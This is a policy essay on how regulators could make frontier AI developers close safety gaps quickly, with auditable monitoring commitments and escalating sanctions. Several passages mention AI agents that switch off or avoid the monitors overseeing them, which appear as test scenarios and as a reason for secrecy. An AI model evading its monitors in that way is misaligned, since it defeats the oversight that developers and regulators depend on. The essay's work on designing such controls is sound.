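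Some standards remain unstated because nobody can write them yet. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework would tie evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term, and would have CAISI work out later how to measure loss of control. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. She compares the framework to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after that law, the government still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident.

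### The case for broad standards

The best argument for a broad standard is that detailed rules go out of date. Congress faced a similar problem in 1914. It thought a complete list of unfair business methods was impossible, so it left the FTC to decide case by case which methods were unfair. AI changes much faster than business methods did then. For instance, a rule that required developers to monitor chat sessions would not cover agents that work for hours without a chat.

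Even a simple numerical threshold can become obsolete, because better algorithms could produce a dangerous model with fewer than the 10^26 operations that most of the US laws and bills use as their threshold. Ayobami proposes letting regulators examine developers case by case from 10^24 operations upwards. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. If training became ten times more efficient, Congress would have to pass another law to keep equally capable models covered.

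Detailed rules also encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose. LabMD had a policy against unauthorised programs, so it would have complied with a rule that only required such a policy. A developer told to connect four named tools to its monitor could connect them and then launch a fifth without monitoring it. A broad duty to monitor internal use would cover the fifth tool without a new rule.

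The Hyperdimensional essay adds that developers do not learn which safeguards work until many people use a model. If so, a detailed standard written before release would be partly guesswork. This argument is stronger for safeguards against misuse by customers than for monitoring a company's own agents, because the developer can gather a lot of experience with that monitoring before release.

#### What precision costs bank examiners

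US bank regulators, by contrast, have been moving to narrow the grounds on which examiners act. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound practice", which banking law had long left undefined. They also proposed to let examiners issue "matters requiring attention" only for a breach of banking law or for a practice that they could reasonably expect to materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve told its own examiners that autumn to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork.

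Supporters of a narrower test can point to the criticism that Silicon Valley Bank received too many findings about processes. A narrower test would make examiners choose which findings to issue, and would give banks much better notice of what they can get in trouble for.

But under a material-harm test, the same bank could have disputed its liquidity findings by arguing that a weakness in an emergency funding plan does no harm unless there is an emergency. Examiners might still have won that argument, but they would have spent even more time gathering proof. It is too early to know how many useful findings the new approach will prevent.

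This drawback would be greater in AI, where the likely harm from a gap is so hard to calculate. If an AI regulator had to show probable material harm before it could record a gap, it would often have to wait for an incident. It would be safer to let auditors record any departure from a standard and to use the likely harm only to decide how strict the response should be.

### Remedies for vague and changeable standards

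#### Name the repair in the final determination

A regulator can keep a broad standard and still give the developer a precise order. For example, it could find that the developer failed to monitor internal use adequately, and order it to connect four named tools to its monitoring system by 1 June and block any new tool until it is connected. A judge would not need to hear from two experts to tell whether the developer had obeyed.

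The regulator may know too little about the developer's systems to choose the right repair. It could ask the developer to propose one, test it, and write the accepted version into the order. The developer could then hardly claim that it didn't understand the requirement. If several repairs might work, the order should specify a result, such as the share of traffic that reaches the monitor, and leave the engineering to the developer.

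If the named repair proves inadequate, the regulator must give the company notice of the proposed change and a chance to respond before amending the order. The Eleventh Circuit objected to courts adding requirements at a hearing about whether a company had obeyed the old ones. For AI, this process needs to finish within days or weeks, with an interim restriction if the gap is dangerous.

#### Publish interpretations

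The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might never have arisen if OpenAI could have asked a regulator before the release whether a High cybersecurity rating alone triggered the safeguards. The regulator could answer within, say, ten working days and publish the answer without confidential details. Other developers with similar wording would then know how the regulator interprets it.

Final determinations can serve the same purpose. When the FTC establishes through litigation that a practice is unfair, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, although those companies may contest the earlier conclusion. An AI law could copy this, so that a published finding about one developer's unmonitored tools would put the rest of the industry on notice. This would work only if the regulator published enough detail for other developers to tell whether the finding applies to them.

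Officials could use interpretations to create new duties. Khan points out that binding requirements come with procedures, including public consultation and a reasoned basis for each change. These procedures make rules slower to adapt, but they also make it harder for the best-informed developer to steer a regulator in private. An interpretation should explain an existing duty, and any new duty should go through consultation.

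#### Approve the assessment method in advance

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would need government approval for its methods before starting work. This would give developers some notice of how an assessor will judge them. But two IVOs could have different approved methods, so the same monitor might pass one IVO's assessment and fail the other's.

Bank stress tests offer a partial solution. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios themselves. The Dodd-Frank Act led the Fed to provide common scenarios, which banks could run through their own models. An AI regulator could similarly write common test situations, such as an agent trying to switch off its monitor, and let each developer show how its own system handles them.

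To stop developers from training their systems to pass, the regulator should publish the method and the pass mark but keep the individual test cases secret, as AVERI did with Gemini, and replace them regularly.

#### Offer narrow safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that takes certain steps from a particular penalty. It gives developers more certainty than a broad standard can and could encourage them to adopt good practices early. Under the FRONTIER Act's safe harbour for assessors, an IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's guidance could not be liable for wilful misconduct.

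A safe harbour could easily lead developers to do no more than it requires. It might also protect a developer that followed an outdated list while knowing that its monitor had stopped working. The protection should therefore expire after perhaps six months or when the developer adopts a much more capable model, and a developer that knows of a serious gap should lose it. It should also cover only penalties, because a company that acted in good faith may not deserve a fine but still has to make the repair.

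#### Require notice before a framework gets weaker

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can change its framework and publish the justification up to 30 days afterwards. It would help a lot if a developer instead had to publish any change that weakens its framework 30 days before it took effect, because a regulator or assessor could then object while the old promise still applied. Improvements could take effect immediately.

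The regulator should also judge an open finding by the wording in force when the auditor made it, so that a developer can't close a gap by deleting the promise. This second rule would matter even more for remediation. Developers would need an exception for emergencies, such as a safeguard that turns out to be dangerous, and the regulator could review any use of the exception afterwards.

Notice would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, because notice gives nobody a veto. To keep a commitment in place, a regulator has to make it a minimum requirement for every developer.

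### Rewriting a commitment so that an auditor can check it

Ayobami criticises promises that a company "may pause development if necessary", and wants frameworks to link each risk level to an action defined in advance. Much the same problem would affect the following promise about internal use: "We monitor internal use of our most capable models as appropriate, and may restrict it if necessary." An auditor could hardly ever show that a developer had broken this. An auditable version might read:

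1. Staff and agents can use models rated High for cybersecurity risk only through tools that send all their traffic to the monitor. We cut off any other tool within 24 hours of finding it.
2. Every month, and before staff get a new model, a team that did not build the monitor plants 60 violations that the builders have not seen.
3. If the monitor catches fewer than 57, staff get no new model, and a person must approve each action by an agent. This continues until we have changed the monitor and it has passed with 60 new violations.
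4. We keep traffic counts and test results for two years and give them to our auditor on request.
5. We publish any weakening of these terms 30 days before it takes effect.

The auditor can check the first term by comparing the number of requests handled by the servers that run the models with the number the monitor received. If the servers handled 100 million requests in a month and the monitor received 94 million, then 6 million bypassed the monitor. The comparison would reveal a fifth unmonitored tool even if nobody had told the auditor about it.

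The pass mark of 57 out of 60 is clear, but chance still affects the result. A monitor that really catches 98 percent of such violations would pass about 97 percent of the time, while one that catches only 90 percent would still pass about 14 percent of the time. If the developer could repeat the test without changing the monitor, the weaker one would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the third term requires a change to the monitor before a retest.

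The auditor still has to judge whether the planted violations resemble what a misbehaving agent would do, and whether a change to the monitor was more than cosmetic. These questions are narrower than whether monitoring was "appropriate", and two experts who disagree about them can at least look at the same 60 cases.

The developer has little reason to adopt the new version voluntarily. It could be fined for breaking its own framework, and the precise text gives it many more ways to do so. A law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum for what companies must promise therefore rewards them for promising as little as possible. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could correct this, but only if the Under Secretary uses them to demand numbers, dates and consequences. The vague version would satisfy rules that only required developers to describe their approach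 to monitoring.

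## Which sanctions make repair cheaper than delay?

A fine speeds up a repair only if it grows while the company waits and the company expects to pay it. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation equals about nine minutes of a large AI developer's revenue. A fine of $1 million a day could speed up a small repair, but probably not one that delays a major product. Evidence from other fields suggests that penalties work much better when they rise for companies that don't respond, and that almost any penalty can be ineffective if the regulator rarely catches violators.

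### The developer's choice

A developer has to pay for a repair whether it does the work now or later. By waiting, it gains the use of its engineers for other projects and the use of the faulty system in the meantime. Delay pays as long as:

daily benefit of waiting > (chance of a sanction × daily sanction) + other expected daily losses

The other losses could be customers who leave or a market that closes to the developer.

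Suppose the developer in the running example gains $400,000 a day by leaving its four tools unmonitored, because a monitor would slow the tools down and take engineers away from product work. The law sets a fine of $1 million a day. If the developer thinks it has a 50 percent chance of paying, the expected fine is $500,000 a day and it should make the repair. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, the expected fine drops to $200,000 a day and waiting is cheaper, unless the gap also costs it more than $200,000 a day in lost business.

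Few companies would write this calculation down, and the people who decide on a repair may not know the law well enough to do it. But it helps identify what a regulator can do: raise the fine, catch more violations, add losses of another kind, or reduce the benefit of waiting, for example by capping growth or production.

The chance of a sanction depends on whether somebody finds the gap and whether an official then acts on it. A good audit settles only the first question. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had documented 31 findings, and the bank could still reasonably expect little to happen soon.

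### Three fines against a developer's revenue

The calculations below assume a developer with revenue of $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day. Press reports gave unaudited figures of roughly this size for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The results are not forecasts of what a court would impose.

If the developer leaves the four tools unmonitored for 100 days, it gains $40 million.

| Maximum fine | Total for a 100-day delay | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of paying at which the delay stops being worthwhile |
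|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day (FRONTIER Act) | $100 million | 0.17% | 40% |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | None; even a certain fine is too small |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.005% | None; even a certain fine is too small |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.8 billion | 3% | About 2% |

The Illinois result depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If it treated each day of the gap as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 100 days would rise from $1 million to $298 million, and the chance of a penalty needed to deter the developer would be about 13 percent. The legislature could remove this uncertainty by adding one sentence to the statute.

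The EU's fine looks by far the strongest, but the Commission would rarely impose anything near the maximum. Its fines under the Digital Services Act have so far been in the hundreds of millions of euros. If the developer expected to pay $200 million instead of $1.8 billion, the break-even chance would rise from 2 percent to 20 percent. A single fine also stops discouraging further delay once a company expects the full amount, because another day adds nothing to it. The Commission can consider the length of an infringement when it sets a fine, so longer delays can still lead to larger fines until the amount reaches the ceiling.

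All of these fines look weaker if the repair would delay an important product. Suppose fixing the monitor would delay the developer's next model, which would bring in $20 million a day after costs. A fine of $1 million a day, even if certain to be imposed, is then a minor expense. Over 100 days the developer would gain $2 billion by releasing the model with the gap still open, more than the largest possible EU fine. A legislature could keep raising the fine to match such profits, but it would be simpler to bar the release until the repair is done.

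### Escalating penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their sanctions as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade a company to comply. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally permanent loss of the licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

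Starting with persuasion saves effort, because many companies will fix a problem when an inspector points it out. Punishing them at once is expensive and may teach them to hide the next problem. But persuasion works partly because both sides know that sanctions will follow if it fails, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to have very severe sanctions that they seldom need. Regulators also need the moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid. A regulator that can only send letters or revoke licences won't revoke a licence over four unmonitored tools, and the developer knows it won't.

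Under the pyramid, the daily sanction in the inequality rises the longer a developer waits. The regulator doesn't have to know in advance what the repair is worth to the developer, because it keeps raising the sanction until the developer acts.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating sanctions step by step may be unsuitable where a risk is potentially catastrophic, and that the regulator may have to start with sanctions near the most severe. They also pointed out that a company's behaviour may depend more on competition or its internal culture than on anything the regulator does. Escalation requires repeated contact, because an inspector who visits every few years can hardly tell whether a company is cooperating.

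Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), based on her research on Australia's competition regulator, argues that tough enforcement looks unfair when businesses and politicians don't regard a violation as morally serious. The regulator may then lose the political support it needs to continue. An AI regulator could easily face this problem over a monitoring gap that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

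#### Evidence from US air pollution

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the value of escalating enforcement of US air-pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts plants into those in compliance, regular violators and high-priority violators. A plant becomes a high-priority violator after repeated violations or an especially serious one. It then faces more inspections, higher fines and explicit deadlines. It can leave this status only after resolving every open violation, including minor ones that would never have put it there.

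One Texas refinery became a high-priority violator in 2011, after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open and the pressure caused a leak containing benzene. In 2012 the refinery had a smaller release, similar to earlier ones, and regulators doubled the fine because it was a high-priority violator. It lost that status in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

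The researchers had records on 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. High-priority violators made this kind of investment in 17.5 percent of quarters, compared with 4.9 percent for regular violators. That difference alone doesn't prove that pressure leads to repairs, because the worst plants also have the most to repair. The researchers modeled the choice between repair and delay to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of having more to repair.

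In the model, the regulator decides each quarter whether to inspect a plant. The regulator then receives information about the plant's compliance, which determines any new violations, any fine and the plant's status. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest. Investing costs money now and improves the plant's chance of returning to compliance over the following two quarters. The plant weighs that cost against the inspections, fines and added scrutiny it expects if it waits, which extends the delay inequality over many quarters.

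Blundell and colleagues inferred from plants' behavior how costly each outcome was to them. For the most common type of plant, an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine, and an inspection as costly as a $37,400 one. They compared the first figure with survey data on pollution-control spending and estimated that a $1 fine may cost a plant about $2.40 in total, probably because of legal work and damage to its reputation.

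They then simulated what would happen if the EPA fined regular and high-priority violators equally:

| Simulated policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter | Plants with high-priority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Equal fines, same total fines | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Equal fines, same pollution damage | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
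| Current escalation, with fines doubled for high-priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |

Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines, or the EPA would need 519 percent more in fines to keep damage where it was. Plants would still invest almost as often under equal fines, so the researchers think the difference comes from which plants invest and when. The EPA can't see how much a repair would cost a particular plant, but under escalation, plants with cheap repairs tend to make them early, while fines are low, and plants with expensive repairs tend to wait until fines rise.

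Doubling the highest fines cut damage by only 3.3 percent. For an AI law with several enforcement steps, this is a reason to worry less about the maximum fine and more about whether the regulator moves from one step to the next.

These results are simulated because the EPA never removed escalation. The simulations also removed the other burdens of high-priority status and kept the inspection policy fixed. The data omit most small improvements in how a plant operates, which might be the cheapest repairs. The direction of the result seems solid to me, but I wouldn't apply the percentages to another industry.

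#### A few developers and one catastrophe

Escalation works partly by keeping penalties for first violations light. In another simulation, the researchers set each violator's fine equal to the additional pollution damage it caused. Average fines became 173 times higher and damage fell by 13.7 percent compared with current policy. The EPA's approach therefore results in somewhat more pollution but much lower fines. That tradeoff is reasonable when a first violation is a modest leak, but terrible when it could involve an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

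This is another reason for AI regulators to match the first restriction to the severity of the finding, and to tighten it if the developer is slow to make repairs.

Sanctions have to apply while a gap is still open, when the developer can still pay and the repair can still help. Severe penalties after a disaster can't replace them, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a developer is worth $500 billion and an unrepaired gap could cause $2 trillion of damage, the developer's owners have at most a quarter of that amount at stake.

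Because there are so few developers, a regulator could meet each of them every month and know who is cooperating, which the EPA can't do with 107,705 plants. But closing one plant rarely disturbs the rest of the economy, whereas thousands of companies and parts of the government may depend on a single developer's models, so the developer can guess that officials will hesitate to use their strongest sanctions.

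### Publicity as a sanction

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, uses the threat of publication to get repairs from audit firms. It inspects the firms' work and publishes a report on each inspection. If the inspectors also criticise a firm's system of quality control, that part of the report stays private at first. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes what follows:

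1. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show what it has done about each criticism.
2. The inspection staff evaluate the evidence and make a recommendation.
3. The PCAOB's board decides whether the firm has dealt with each criticism to its satisfaction.
4. The firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review an unfavourable decision.
5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

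The staff ask whether the firm has really changed something, whether the change addresses the specific criticism, and whether the change is designed well enough. They also look at how much of it was in operation by the end of the 12 months and whether it works, or probably will. A firm that can't finish in time may still get a favourable decision if it has made serious progress and has a good reason for not finishing the rest.

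The staff expect more when a criticism recurs. They may reject a repair that satisfied them the first time, and they may consider training and internal messages alone too weak. AI regulators could use the same rule. If an auditor finds unmonitored tools two years in a row, another reminder to employees shouldn't count as a repair.

However, the threat doesn't grow during the year. A firm that fixes the problem in the second month gets the same privacy as one that fixes it in the eleventh, so firms lose little by waiting for most of the year. The PCAOB reduces this problem by expecting the largest firms to submit a written plan within 60 days. An AI developer's private period would have to be much shorter than 12 months.

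#### What happened after publication

Studies disagree about how much publication harms audit firms. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 reports that became public between 2004 and 2012. Among the smaller US firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, the number of published defects influenced whether a firm gave up its PCAOB registration and with it the right to audit public companies. Most dismissals by clients and resignations by auditors came within a year of publication. The timing suggests that publication mattered, though a firm with poor quality control may lose clients even without it.

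Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) compared changes in audit firms' market share to test whether clients react to the PCAOB's criticisms. They concluded that clients seemed to know about the criticisms before the PCAOB released them, and doubted that earlier findings of a reaction apply generally. If they are right, some of the commercial damage happens during the year when the criticisms are still private, and publication adds less pressure than the rule's drafters hoped.

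AI customers have even less reason to react. A public company needs an auditor whom investors trust, so a defect at the audit firm affects it directly. A company that buys a coding model may not care that the developer's staff use four unmonitored tools, since any harm would probably fall on someone else. Publicity might put more pressure on developers through investors, employees and legislators, but I wouldn't rely on it alone.

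It also depends on a regulator willing to criticise. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). In the 2025 inspections, 8 percent of the four largest firms' inspected audits had serious deficiencies, down from 20 percent a year earlier and 26 percent the year before that. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 share would have been 14 to 17 percent.

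The author suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings, but calls any explanation speculative. The firms may have improved. These figures cover findings on individual audits, which the PCAOB publishes straight away. But firms see all their findings in draft and can challenge them in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the firms or the regulator changed. The threat of publication would give a firm little reason to fix a problem if getting the finding deleted were easier.

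#### Security reasons for secrecy

AI audit findings can be more dangerous to publish than criticisms of an accounting firm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety and security details should stay confidential. They suggest that auditors and companies publish a summary or a redacted report, and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

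The PCAOB's rule would be a poor fit here because it makes public the defects that a firm hasn't repaired, which are the ones attackers can use. An exact account of how agents avoid a monitor might also reach the agents, which can often search the web.

When a developer misses its deadline, a regulator could publish the developer's name, the severity of the finding, the date of discovery and the missed deadline, but withhold the technical details until the developer has made the repair. An announcement that a developer has had a serious monitoring gap for 90 days would be embarrassing enough without those details.

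Developers will ask for more secrecy than they need, since a redaction that hides a vulnerability can also hide an embarrassment. Someone outside the company should therefore approve redactions. Illinois developers must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Investigators could later compare that copy with the redacted version, which may discourage the worst abuses.

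### Penalties with a low chance of detection

New York City has required audits of hiring algorithms since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell candidates about the tools. The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

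For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents at 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and transparency notices from 13.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, hasn't found an auditor yet, or has decided to withhold a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

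In theory, fines for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year. An employer that posts evidence of bias might face a discrimination case that costs much more, so not posting it could be cheaper even if the city fined the employer every day. The law also doesn't require an employer to repair a biased tool, so a company can comply fully without changing anything.

A fine was very unlikely in any case. Enforcement depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none when they wrote. A rejected applicant would rarely know that an algorithm had been involved, let alone that the law covers it.

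In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city agency had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the agency. Agency staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

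If all 17 cases were real violations, the agency noticed about 6 percent of them. At that rate, a fine of $1,500 a day amounts to an expected $88 a day for a violator under review. If the agency reviewed only one employer in ten, the expected fine would fall to about $9 a day. The 17 cases are only potential violations, so the detection rate may have been higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make much difference.

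Even a much larger penalty would fail to deter delay if violations were rarely detected. With about a 6 percent chance of detection, a fine of $1 million a day has an expected cost of about $59,000, far less than the $400,000 that the developer in the example gains by waiting. A legislature could compensate by multiplying the fine by 17, but hiring people who can recognise a violation would be cheaper, and fairer to the few companies that get caught.

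DLA Piper reports that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency will route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools.

Frontier AI laws avoid some of these problems. They cover developers mainly on the basis of computing power and revenue, which leaves companies less room to argue that they are exempt. Illinois will also have so few large developers that its Attorney General could read every audit report. But officials would still need enough technical knowledge to notice when an auditor had called a serious gap immaterial. New York's agency missed most of the potential problems even with access to the posted audits.

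### Contracts, insurance and licences

#### Government contracts

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI require audits of frontier developers, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer that wants the contract then has to show the government its audit findings, so the government doesn't have to discover them itself.

If the developer in the example earned $2 billion a year from federal contracts, losing them would cost it about $5.5 million a day in revenue, more than five times the proposed daily fine. US agencies can already exclude a contractor they no longer consider responsible, usually for up to three years, though the purpose is to protect the government, not to punish the company.

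An agency that relies on a developer's model may be reluctant to give it up over four tools. A milder clause could let the government keep 10 percent of each day's payments while a serious repair is overdue. On a contract worth $2 billion a year, the developer would lose about $550,000 a day, which is more than it gains by waiting. The government would have to keep the money for good, because a developer that gets it back later loses only the interest.

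Such a clause should depend on an independent auditor's finding and a written test for closing that finding. Otherwise officials could use the clause against a company they dislike for other reasons.

#### Insurance

An insurer that reads the audit report can charge more while a gap is open, or refuse to insure the developer. It has good reason to check that the repair works, because its own money is at risk. But the extra premium might be too small to matter. If the developer had $500 million of cover and its premium rose from 2 percent to 5 percent of that amount, it would pay another $15 million a year, or about $41,000 a day. The insurer also charges only for losses up to the policy limit, so the premium leaves out most of the cost of a catastrophe.

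Losing the insurance altogether could hurt a developer far more if its customers insist on it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, and to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude such risks from their policies. If governments did both, a developer whose insurer withdrew cover over an open finding could also lose its government business. Because the insurer might be wrong or too cautious, the developer would need time to find another one.

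Insurance could also get old repairs rechecked without a regulator's order. Insurers would have to require a current audit, and audit conclusions would have to expire once their assumptions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

#### Licences

Revoking a licence is the most severe sanction in the pyramid, and regulators have good reasons to fear using it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up its right to audit public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. The collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, which made it harder for regulators to threaten any of them with the same fate.

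AI developers are in a similar position because there are so few of them. The US also has no general licence for developing frontier models, so a regulator would have nothing to revoke unless Congress created one. If it does, the licence should be divisible. A regulator could then suspend for 30 days a developer's right to run one class of model internally, and renew the suspension only if the gap was still open. The developer would start losing money on the first day but would survive if the regulator turned out to be wrong.
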